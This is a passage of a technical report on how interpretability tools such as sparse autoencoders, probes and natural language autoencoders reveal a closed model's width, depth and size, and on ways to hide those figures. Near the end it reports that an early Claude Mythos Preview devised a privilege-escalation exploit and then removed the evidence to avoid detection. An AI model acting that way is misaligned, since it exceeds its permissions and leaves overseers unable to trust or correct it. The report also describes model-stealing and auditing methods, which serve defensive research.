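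Even a complete vocabulary would add little to an estimate of a model's size. At a width of 4,096, an embedding table with 48,813 entries would have 0.2 billion parameters, and one with 15,283 entries would have 0.06 billion.

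## Probes and natural language autoencoders: the least and the most revealing tools

A linear probe usually discloses only a model's width, while a cross-layer transcoder also discloses the model's depth. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which are trained copies of the model under study, disclose the most.

### Probes on production models

Google and Anthropic both run probes on models they sell, to catch users who want help with cyberattacks or weapons. Neither company gives those models' dimensions in its papers on these probes.

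Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash read a single layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* places that layer halfway through the model and gives the model's width only as d. The researchers prefer a nonlinear probe, which passes each token's vector through a small MLP with two layers of 100 units and then uses 10 attention heads to weight the tokens. One dimension of the MLP's first matrix is d, so releasing the probe would disclose Gemini's width. The 100 units and 10 heads are features of the probe, not of Gemini.

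Anthropic's first study of this kind covered models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) omits architectural details and true costs, citing commercial reasons. One of its detectors reuses the main model and retrains only the last layer. Running that extra layer takes about 1/L of the compute needed to run the whole model, where L is the number of layers, so the detector's true cost would have revealed the model's depth.

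They instead published a figure for this detector of 4.25% of the main model's compute, which their table marks as illustrative, so it is no evidence of the model's real depth. A reader could easily infer 80 layers from it, because the same table attributes 3% to processing a short question added to the prompt, and the remaining 1.25% is exactly one eightieth.

A sentence elsewhere in the study is better evidence. The team also retrained the last 2, 4, 8 and more layers, "up to half of the model's layers", and the results stop at 16, so the model has at least 32 layers. If the team kept doubling for as long as it could, 32 layers must have been more than half, so the model has at most 63. That upper limit doesn't hold if the team stopped at 16 for some other reason, which it may have. If the limit does hold, and the model has the same depth as Claude 3 Sonnet itself, this counts against the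 80 and 96 layers that outsiders had assumed.

### One probe for every layer

A probe can also read several layers at once by joining their vectors end to end. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe on all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and a later version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. The all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in a test set, and probes that read fewer layers always did worse. A developer who switched to a single-layer probe to hide the model's depth would weaken the safeguard.

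An all-layer probe has L·d weights. For Gemma 3 27B, that would be 62 × 5,376 = 333,312. Suppose an outsider knew only this product, and assumed that the width is a multiple of 64 and is 73 to 128 times the depth, as in Alibaba's dense Qwen models. Only two combinations fit:

| Layers | Width | 12·L·d² estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 5,952 | 23.8 billion |
| 62 | 5,376 | 21.5 billion |

An outsider could learn almost as much about the model's size from a 1.3-megabyte file as from the 248 residual stream SAEs in Gemma Scope 2.

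The probe's weights might settle the question. A given dimension of the residual stream carries similar information in neighboring layers. If the probe gives it similar weights there, the list of weights will show a pattern that repeats every 5,376 entries.

The Claude probe's length isn't public. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B to illustrate how much compute the probe needs, but they get the model's dimensions wrong, using 46 layers (the depth of Gemma 2 27B) and a width of 4,096. With the right dimensions, the probe needs about 667,000 operations per token instead of 377,000. Their conclusion still holds, because a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

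The figures reported for Claude give relative computation, which allows a rough comparison between two of its models. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system takes roughly 1% of the computation used for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. The probe takes almost no computation, so nearly all of that 1% must come from the second classifier. Dividing 1% by 5.5% suggests that Haiku 4.5 takes about 18% as much computation as Opus 4.0 on the same text.

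This figure is rough because "roughly 1%" could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which gives a range of 9% to 27%, and because the 5.5% comes from Sonnet 4.5 traffic. It is a ratio between two closed models, so it doesn't determine the size of either.

A probe on one attention head would reveal the head size, which an attention SAE does not. For Gemma 3 27B, the probe would have 128 weights. An attention SAE for the same model takes 4,096 inputs, so anyone with both could divide 4,096 by 128 to get the correct number of heads, 32.

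### How an NLA works

An NLA has two parts. The activation verbalizer takes a vector from the model under study (the target) and writes a few short paragraphs about what the vector represents. The activation reconstructor tries to rebuild the vector from those paragraphs. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must have captured much of the information in the original.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the verbalizer the same architecture as the target. They prompt it for a description and replace the embedding of one special token in the prompt with the vector to be described. The reconstructor is also a copy of the target, but it stops at the layer the vector came from. A learned linear map then turns the vector at its last token into the reconstruction.

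Plain copies of the target trained badly. The verbalizer had never been given a vector from a middle layer in place of a token embedding, and it produced nonsense. Training therefore starts by fine-tuning both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of short texts. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the vector, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. At this stage the NLA typically explains 30 to 40% of the variance in the vectors.

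Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer more for descriptions that give a smaller reconstruction error, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions with the original vectors as targets. The finished NLAs explain 60 to 80% of the variance. Their descriptions also contain invented details, so the team trusts recurring themes more than single claims.

### What releasing a verbalizer would give away

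A verbalizer contains every kind of matrix the target has. The matrix shapes reveal the hidden size of the MLP blocks, the number of experts, the vocabulary size and the exact parameter count, none of which a residual stream SAE shows. A verbalizer also needs a tokenizer and a configuration file to run, and the file has to include details the shapes don't determine, such as the head size and the number of experts that run for each token.

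Revealing the architecture would be the smaller loss, because the file also contains a lightly retrained version of the model's weights. kitft's model card for one released verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, says that fine-tuning has entirely repurposed the model and that it isn't useful as a general language model. But it still contains much of the target model's knowledge, and a competitor could train it further.

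An NLA for a closed model could leak parts of the training data as well as the design. In one experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training). They made an NLA from this model using only generic text that never mentioned the study, but the NLA's explanations still sometimes named it.

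Activation oracles answer specific questions about a vector instead of describing it freely. They carry the same risk if they are full copies. The team made theirs by further training Claude Opus 4.6 verbalizers.

### The models Anthropic chose

Anthropic used NLAs on Claude but released them only for open-weight models, which isn't surprising given all this. kitft's Hugging Face collection, *NLA Models*, has a verbalizer and a reconstructor for each of four models.

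| Model | Layer in the file name | Layers in the model | Verbalizer parameters | Reconstructor parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 | 28 | 8 billion | 5 billion |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32 | 48 | 12 billion | 8 billion |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41 | 62 | 27 billion | 19 billion |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 80 | 71 billion | 47 billion |

Releasing only the reconstructor wouldn't protect a closed model much. The reconstructor lacks the model's later layers, but it contains the embedding table and the complete attention and MLP blocks of the earlier ones. An outsider would need only the number of missing layers to work out the model's total size.

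The NLA paper makes that number easy to guess. Its method section calls the layer "middle-to-late", but a later section says that the NLAs for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 read a layer two-thirds of the way through. If the open models use the same fraction, multiplying the layer number by 1.5 should give the depth. After rounding, this works for the two Gemma models and Llama, but it gives 30 instead of 28 for Qwen.

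As with the 2024 SAEs, the fraction alone isn't enough to work out a Claude model's depth. The NLA for the altered Haiku 3.5 has an even vaguer label, "just before the model's midpoint".

The same division between open and closed models applies to training compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the paper reports that reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, but it gives no similar figure for Opus 4.6. With that figure and the number of training steps, readers could have roughly compared the two models' sizes.

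Outsiders don't need the weights to use an NLA. Neuronpedia hosts NLAs for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B and lets each user request 120 explanations an hour, for up to 16 tokens at a time. Users of such a service get text but no matrices, although the text could include information from the training data.

### Adapters

Copying a whole model is expensive, so several independent NLAs use low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves the original weights alone and stores only a change to them. If a weight matrix W has m rows and n columns, the adapted model uses

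W + B·A

where B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank, r, is a small number that the developer chooses, so the adapter takes up little space. But m and n are still there for anyone to read.

*Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, a small reproduction of Anthropic's method, uses rank-16 adapters on all seven attention and MLP matrices. The shapes below follow from the model's public configuration.

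| Matrix in each layer | A | B | What the shapes disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 16 × 2,048 | 2,048 × 16 | Width; number of heads times head size |
| Keys and values (two matrices) | 16 × 2,048 | 1,024 × 16 | Number of key-value heads times head size |
| Attention output | 16 × 2,048 | 2,048 × 16 | The same as the queries |
| MLP gate and up (two matrices) | 16 × 2,048 | 6,144 × 16 | MLP hidden size |
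| MLP down | 16 × 6,144 | 2,048 × 16 | MLP hidden size |

The key and value adapters have half as many rows as the query adapter, so two query heads must share each set of keys and values. No SAE in Gemma Scope 2 or Qwen-Scope reveals this sharing. Neither the adapters nor attention SAEs reveal the head size.

If the adapter covers every layer, an outsider can also calculate the number of non-embedding parameters. In this model, each layer has 3d² attention parameters and 9d² MLP parameters, where d is the width, so the 28 layers have 1.4 billion in total. The 12·L·d² rule is exactly right here, but someone with only SAEs couldn't know that. For Gemma 3 27B, the rule gives 21.5 billion, while an adapter on the same seven matrices would give the true count of 25.6 billion.

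The adapter does all this with about 17 million parameters across 28 layers, roughly an eighth as many as one of Alibaba's SAEs has for a single layer of the same model.

How much an adapter discloses depends on which matrices it modifies. *nanoNLA gemma4 rl* is an adapter-based NLA for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. An adapter with separate updates for each expert would disclose that the model has 128 experts, each with a hidden size of 704, while one that modified only the attention matrices would disclose neither number.

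Counting a tool's extra parts can mislead an outsider. *nla phi4 universal ar v2*, a reconstructor for Microsoft's Phi-4, combines an adapter with seven output matrices, one for each layer it was trained to reconstruct. The matrices reveal Phi-4's width, 5,120, but there are seven only because the tool's maker chose seven layers.

Publishing an adapter for a closed model would be odd, because it discloses more of the architecture than an SAE, yet outsiders couldn't run it without the original weights. Open models don't have this problem. For example, ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)* includes the base model in the same repository as the adapters.

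## What the tools reveal in common, and how much can be hidden

The table compares the tools from the earlier sections, assuming the publisher has removed names, layer numbers and other optional labels. "Encoded" means a shape or count in the weights gives the fact directly. "Inferable" means an outsider also needs an assumption or a second fact. The expert column applies only to MoE models.

| Tool | Width | Depth | Attention dimensions | MLP width | Expert count | Tokenizer | Total parameters |
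|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream SAE, one layer | Encoded | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Residual stream SAEs, every layer | Encoded | Encoded | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Inferable |
| Attention SAE, one layer | Absent | Absent | Encoded | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Transcoder, or crosscoder on a few layers | Encoded | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
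| Cross-layer transcoder | Encoded | Encoded | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Inferable |
| Linear probe, one layer | Encoded | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Linear probe, all layers joined | Inferable | Inferable | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Inferable |
| Probe on every layer's router | Absent | Inferable | Absent | Absent | Inferable | Absent | Absent |
| SAE with a dictionary per expert | Encoded | Absent | Absent | Absent | Encoded | Absent | Absent |
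| NLA adapter on all attention and MLP matrices | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Absent | Inferable |
| NLA reconstructor | Encoded | Inferable | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Inferable |
| NLA verbalizer | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded | Encoded |

Nine of the twelve tools encode the model's width. Four encode its depth, and all four cover every layer. Only the verbalizer, which is a full copy of the model, encodes the total parameter count.

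A tool reveals the sizes inside a block only if it reads from inside the block, or if it contains copies of the block's matrices or changes to those matrices. A developer who releases no such tools, and covers only one layer, only has the model's width left to hide.

### Rotation

A publisher can disguise an SAE by rotating the space it works in. Multiplying every activation x by an orthogonal matrix Q changes the coordinates but preserves lengths and angles. The encoder E becomes E·Qᵀ and the decoder D becomes Q·D. Since (E·Qᵀ)·(Q·x) = E·x, every feature gets the same score, and the SAE loses no accuracy. *SliceGPT* (2024) proves similarly that rotating a whole transformer's residual stream together with the weights around it leaves the model's output unchanged.

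Rotation hides which coordinates are unusual. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every model examined so far has a handful of coordinates that reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. An SAE's decoder could show where they are. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotation to remove such outliers so that a model can run on 4-bit numbers, and the same operation would remove them from a published tool.

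It would also remove the boundaries between heads in an attention SAE and, if each layer had a different rotation, the repeating pattern in an all-layer probe.

But Q is a d × d matrix, where d is the model's width, so the rotated SAE has the same shape as the original. Rotation also preserves the angles between features, so if the features of an MoE model's SAE form a cluster for each expert, they still do after rotation. Rotation doesn't reliably disguise where a model came from either. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a test for whether two models are related that still works after someone rotates one of them, although it needs the weights of both.

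### Padding

A publisher could hide the width by padding the vectors with zeros. Rows of zeros in the decoder would be easy to spot, so the publisher would also rotate the padded vectors. The example below has a true width of 2, padded to 3.

| Feature | True direction | Padded | Padded and rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 3) | (0, 3, 0) | (−2, 2, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 3) | (3, 3, 0) | (0, 3, 3) |
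| 4 | (3, −3) | (3, −3, 0) | (4, −1, 1) |

The four vectors in the last column have three numbers each, but the third is always half the first plus the second, so all four lie in a single plane. The decoder's rank is therefore still 2, the true width.

The same is true at full size. If Alibaba had padded an SAE for Qwen3-1.7B from 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions, its 32,768 features would still span only 2,048 dimensions, and a laptop could calculate that number in minutes. Because computers round numbers, the usual method is to calculate the feature matrix's singular values, which measure its strength in each independent direction, and look for a sharp drop.

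Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method on closed models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, without any interpretability tool. They collected the scores that OpenAI's ada and babbage models gave to possible next tokens. A model computes these scores from a vector whose length is the model's width, d, so they vary in only d dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. The width was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and finding them cost about $1 and $2 respectively. OpenAI confirmed both widths.

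The estimated rank can be slightly too low. For GPT-2 small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because about a dozen dimensions carry very little signal. Rounding up to the next multiple of 64 corrects this. The error could be larger for a tool trained on the final output of an attention block. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that about a quarter of the singular values of that output in Llama 3.1 8B are less than 1% of the largest.

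Padding a probe can hide the model's width. A linear probe is a single vector, which has rank 1 whatever its length, so a padded and rotated probe gives only an upper limit on the width. Google DeepMind could pad its nonlinear Gemini probes in the same way, because their first matrix feeds only 100 units and can't have a rank above 100. Padding an all-layer probe would hide the product of width and depth.

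### Noise and decoy dimensions

Padding an SAE fails to hide a model's width because the extra dimensions contain nothing. Carlini and colleagues suggest filling them with noise. They made GPT-2 small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding directions to its final matrix and feeding them random numbers small enough to have little effect on the predictions.

A publisher could do something similar with an SAE by appending 256 random numbers to each feature's direction and rotating the result. The developer could undo the rotation and drop the extra numbers, so the SAE would lose no accuracy.

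The random numbers would distort the features' geometry for outsiders who study it. If they made up a quarter of each direction's squared length, two features with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would appear to have one of about 0.6. Outsiders might also detect the decoys, since independent random numbers tend to produce a run of nearly equal singular values.

Noise that nobody can remove makes the tool worse for everyone. In *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?*, Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between hiding a model's width and preserving its accuracy. They added noise to the output scores of Mistral-7B, which has a width of 4,096. With weak noise, the singular values still dropped sharply at 4,096. Directly adding enough noise to hide the drop cut the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 57.8% to between 44.8% and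 55.3%. A gentler method, which first reshapes the scores to help preserve their order, kept accuracy at 56.6%.

These figures don't carry over directly to SAEs, where errors affect reconstructions instead of answers. But outsiders could still average away most of the noise if a publisher released many copies of the same weights with fresh noise in each. In Boyle and colleagues' tests, independent noise began to fail as a defense at around 40 copies.

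### Projection to fewer dimensions

A publisher could also train the tool on activations projected into fewer dimensions and keep the projection matrix private, so that the tool's shape reveals only a minimum for the model's width. Publishing an equivalent probe for the original activations would reveal the full width. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) shows how to convert a probe trained in 64 dimensions into one of this kind that gives identical scores.

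Probes lose little accuracy when activations are projected into fewer dimensions, since each probe detects only one property. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probes on Qwen3-1.7B used between 4 and 64 dimensions out of 2,048, and their best accuracy varied by at most 5 percentage points over that range.

SAEs lose much more because they have to reconstruct the whole vector. Wang and colleagues replaced activations in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B with versions that kept only the strongest directions. They measured how much of the model's predictive performance remained, on a scale where deleting the activations scores zero.

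| Activation | Dimensions needed to recover 99% | Out of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 96.9% | About 3,970 |
| MLP output | 95.3% | About 3,900 |
| Attention output | 39.1% | About 1,600 |

A residual stream SAE with 3,970 dimensions would hide almost nothing, since anyone would guess that the true width was 4,096. A score of 99% on this scale also isn't as good as it sounds. Gao and colleagues report that the GPT-4 SAE scores 98.2%, even though using its reconstructions degrades the model as much as cutting its pretraining compute by 90%.

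Stronger projection degrades performance more. In *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) permanently removed dimensions from the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B. Its score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 85.3% to 81.4% when they removed a tenth of the dimensions, and to 75.1% when they removed a fifth. They cut the stream throughout the model, so shortening the input to one SAE should do less damage. Even so, hiding a fifth of the width lowers an outsider's 12·L·d² estimate of the parameter count by only 36%, which is little concealment for a noticeably worse tool.

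### Keeping the weights private

A developer can keep the weights private and let people send queries, instead of releasing the weights in disguised form. Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* releases SAEs that already powered Ember, the company's hosted service. Llama's dimensions were public anyway, but the developer of a closed model could offer a hosted service permanently and never release the SAEs.

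The service would have to limit what it returns. If it returned every feature's score before the SAE sets the low ones to zero, outsiders could collect scores for slightly more than d prompts and calculate the width, d, as Carlini and colleagues did. Returning only the few strongest features would block this simple version of the attack. The service also couldn't accept or return raw activation vectors, because their length is the width.

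Hosting also limits the scale of outside research. At Neuronpedia's default limit for the NLAs that Anthropic trained, explaining a million tokens would take about 22 days, although researchers can ask for a higher limit.

Publishing only feature displays, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, is cheaper and gives away less. But readers can't test a feature on new text, and the examples can mislead them. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "stop" in "don't stop" and "can't stop". A reader who saw only those examples might conclude that it responds to the word "stop" in general. With a hosted service, they could check whether it also responds to "bus stop".

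Releasing tools for an open-weight stand-in discloses nothing about the closed model and lets other researchers run any experiment they like. This is enough to improve the method, but the results may not transfer to the closed model. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error, so the right settings for GPT-2 small don't directly apply to GPT-4.

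A stand-in such as Gemma or Llama also can't reveal problems specific to the closed model. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to training data that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated responses.

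### Who could use a closed model's tools

Without a closed model's activations, outsiders could study the geometry of its SAE's features, such as which ones point in similar directions or form clusters, but they couldn't see when any feature is active.

Someone who has a model's SAE might be able to label some of its features without running any text. Neuronpedia did this for Gemma 3 27B by giving SAE features directly to the verbalizer that Anthropic trained for that model. The descriptions sometimes matched the texts that activate the feature, though Neuronpedia's team doesn't know why this works and warns against relying on it. Doing the same for a closed model would also require access to its verbalizer, and releasing that would disclose far more than releasing the SAE.

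A public release therefore discloses information about the model but is of little use to most people. Some outsiders, however, have access to the model's activations or could get it. An auditor or partner government with that access could use the developer's SAEs, probes or NLAs to look for deception and other dangerous behavior.

The developers' own audits suggest that this would be valuable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. NLA explanations described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model were more successful when they had an NLA.

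But auditors and governments don't need a public release, because the developer can give them the tools privately. Developers have shared sensitive access this way before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Using an SAE would also require access to the models' activations, which is a further step.

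Anyone who can use the SAE already knows the model's width, because it is the length of every activation vector they record. Sharing the SAE with them privately reveals no new dimensions of the model. Publishing it also reveals the width to people who can hardly use the SAE.

Publishing the tool would also let auditors confirm that they had all received the same one. Publishing only a cryptographic hash of the file would do the same, because this short code, calculated from the file, changes if anyone alters the weights. A SHA-256 hash has 256 bits whether the file is a probe or a three-terabyte SAE, so it wouldn't reveal the model's width.

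## What is already public about comparable models

Several AI developers publish their models' full dimensions along with the weights. A competitor can use these to guess a closed model's dimensions, so the value of learning its exact width depends on how much that improves the guess.

### The strongest open-weight models

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the November 2026 ranking in Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. Tencent's Hy4, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came next. The table covers models from three of these four developers, along with Alibaba's largest open model and, for comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 2025. It lists Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 rather than K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 because the newer models are further-trained versions with the same width and depth.

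| | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2026 | August 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 | August 2025 |
| Width | 7,168 | 8,192 | 7,168 | 6,144 | 5,120 | 2,880 |
| Layers | 93 | 92 | 61 | 78 | 40 | 36 |
| Attention | 69 linear layers, 24 full | 69 linear layers, 23 full | Compressed and sparse | Sparse | Sliding window, compressed and sparse | Half sliding window, half full |
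| Heads | 96 | 64 | 128 | 64 | — | 64 |
| Experts per layer | 896 | 512 | 384 | 256 | 384 | 128 |
| Experts run per token | 16 + 2 shared | 10 + 1 shared | 6 + 1 shared | 8 + 1 shared | 6 + 1 shared | 4 |
| Vocabulary | 163,840 | 248,320 | 129,280 | 154,880 | 129,280 | 201,088 |
| Total parameters | 2.8 trillion | 2.4 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 744 billion | 552 billion | 117 billion |
| Active parameters | 104 billion | 95 billion | 49 billion | 40 billion | 16 billion | 5.1 billion |

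Shared experts run for every token, while the router picks the others. The head count for Qwen3.8 applies to its full-attention layers.

Most of these numbers come from the developers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, Qwen's model card and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) each give a nearly complete column. For GLM-5.2, SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* quotes the model's public configuration file. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running that model, doesn't give the number of heads.

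Even an exact parameter count can depend on what it includes. Z.ai gives 744 billion for the GLM-5 family, but SemiAnalysis reports that the GLM-5.2 files contain 753 billion. The difference is about the size of one MoE layer, so the files probably include the extra layer that the model uses to predict several tokens at once.

### Where the numbers agree and where they don't

Across the five models from 2026, width varies by a factor of only 1.6, while total parameter count varies by a factor of five. All five widths are multiples of 1,024, but the older gpt-oss-120b has a width of 2,880, which few people would have guessed.

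The six models also have similar proportions. They are between 77 and 128 times as wide as they are deep, almost the same range as Alibaba's dense models in Qwen-Scope. Each of the six uses between 3% and 5.4% of its parameters for any one token.

Some models match even more closely. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Hy4 with 78 layers, 256 experts per layer, eight experts chosen per token and one shared expert, the same as GLM-5.2. A different company made Hy4, but its 770 billion parameters are only 3% more than GLM-5.2 has. Developers sometimes reuse a published design. Raschka also lists a German-English model that keeps the architecture of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano.

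The number and size of the experts vary much more. According to *DeepSeek V4*, a website on the model's technical details, DeepSeek V4-Pro has the same width, depth and number of heads as DeepSeek V3. It has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, up from 671 billion, because DeepSeek increased the experts per layer from 256 to 384 and each expert's hidden size from 2,048 to 3,072. Residual stream SAEs for the two models could still have the same shape.

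Experts account for most of the parameters in all of these models. In gpt-oss-120b, the MLP blocks contain 114.7 billion of the 116.8 billion parameters, and attention contains less than 1 billion. In DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the attention matrices, routers and other dense parts add up to 7.4 billion, or 1.3% of the 552 billion parameters.

The other main difference is attention. Full attention compares each token with all earlier ones, which takes much more compute as texts get longer. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 use it in only about a quarter of their layers, and the rest use linear attention, which keeps a running summary of fixed size. GLM-5.2 instead selects 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. DeepSeek V4-Pro compresses groups of tokens into single entries and, in some layers, attends only to the most relevant entries.

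### Designs that make the shapes harder to read

Some of the newest designs could mislead an outsider who has correct numbers from an interpretability tool.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash carries its residual stream as four parallel copies, each with 5,120 numbers. An SAE for this model could read one copy, an average of the four, or all four joined end to end, which would give it 4 × 5,120 = 20,480 inputs. Mistaking 20,480 for the model's width would raise the parameter estimate from the 12·L·d² rule to 201 billion, compared with 12.6 billion for a width of 5,120.

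Kimi K3's MoE blocks compress each token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the experts process it. The model has 92 MoE layers and 896 experts with a hidden size of 3,072. With these figures, the usual formula for expert parameters gives 2.7 trillion using the compressed width, which is close to the real total, and 5.4 trillion using the full width. An outsider who knew the full width, the depth, the number of experts and their hidden size, but not the compressed width, could therefore overestimate the model's size by a factor of two.

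Depth can also be ambiguous. GLM-5.4, which Z.ai announced in November 2026, runs some of its layers twice, which the company says makes the network deeper without adding parameters (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Raschka, the model has 78 distinct layers but applies 106 layers to each token. The activations differ between the first and second pass, so a cross-layer transcoder might well have 106 groups of features. An outsider who assumed 106 separate layers would overestimate the parameter count by about a third.

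DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also stores 196 billion parameters, separate from the 552 billion, in two lookup tables for short sequences of tokens. The size of these tables doesn't affect the dimensions of any SAE on the residual stream. The model activates 8 billion parameters for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, because only half of its layers have to process the prompt (DeepSeek, 2026).

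### A guessing test

The table below groups nine open models by width to help judge how well a competent engineer could guess the dimensions of a closed model, knowing only that it is a large MoE. Four of the nine do not appear above. DeepSeek V4-Flash's width and depth match the defaults in NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.models.deepseek_v4.config*, and GLM-5.3-Flash's dimensions are on the specifications page *GLM-5.3 Flash*. The other two, by Meta and the research project Marin, are from Raschka's gallery.

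| Width | Models | Layers | Active parameters | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | DeepSeek V4-Flash; GLM-5.3-Flash | 43; 45 | 13 billion; 18 billion | 284 billion; 320 billion |
| 5,120 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 40 | 16 billion | 552 billion |
| 6,144 | Marin's model; GLM-5.2 | 48; 78 | 23 billion; 40 billion | 535 billion; 744 billion |
| 7,168 | DeepSeek V4-Pro; Kimi K3 | 61; 93 | 49 billion; 104 billion | 1.6 trillion; 2.8 trillion |
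| 8,192 | Meta's model; Qwen3.8 | 62; 92 | 42 billion; 95 billion | 816 billion; 2.4 trillion |

From these models, the engineer would guess a width from 4,096 to 8,192 and a depth from 40 to 93 layers. If the width is a multiple of 1,024, it has only five possible values.

The total parameter count is much less certain, since the largest of the nine models has ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Knowing how capable the closed model is might not narrow the range much. Artificial Analysis scores Alibaba's 180-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 320 and the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 at 318.

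To measure how much knowing the width improves a size estimate, one can hide each model's size in turn and estimate it from the other eight models. Without any dimensions, a reasonable guess is the geometric mean of the other models' sizes. With the width, the estimate comes from a curve of size against width fitted to the other models. With the depth too, the estimate is 12·L·d², where L is the depth and d is the width, multiplied by the average ratio of real size to 12·L·d² in the other models.

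| What the engineer knows | Typical error, total parameters | Typical error, active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the model is a large MoE | Factor of 2.1 | Factor of 2.0 |
| Exact width | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 1.5 |
| Exact width and depth | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 1.2 |

A factor of 1.5 means the estimate is typically 50% too high or a third too low. The width helps, but individual estimates can still be far off. For example, the width alone gives about 1.1 trillion parameters for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, and 2.4 trillion for Meta's model, which has 816 billion. Adding the depth improves the estimate of active parameters more than the estimate of total parameters, because the total depends mainly on the experts.

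For these nine models, the 12·L·d² rule gives between 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash) and 119% (Meta's model) of the active parameters. That is a wider range than the 62% to 73% it gave for the smaller MoE models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B. The error factors are only approximate, because nine models is a small sample and three of them come from DeepSeek.

### How far the open models trail

The test assumes that closed models resemble open ones, which is more plausible if the open models are nearly as capable. In May 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general ability was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

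The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on 100 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in compiled programs. It took full control of the program in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview, according to a passage that Willison quotes. The earlier GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded.

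Moonshot AI compared Kimi K3 with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the leading closed models in July 2026. The three models scored within two percentage points of each other on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They differed more on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, where Kimi K3 scored 43.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 44.5% and Claude Fable 5 53.3%.

Open models are therefore comparable to closed ones from about six months earlier. That makes them a reasonable guide to which designs work well, but they could differ a lot from the closed models in size.

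### What closed developers disclose

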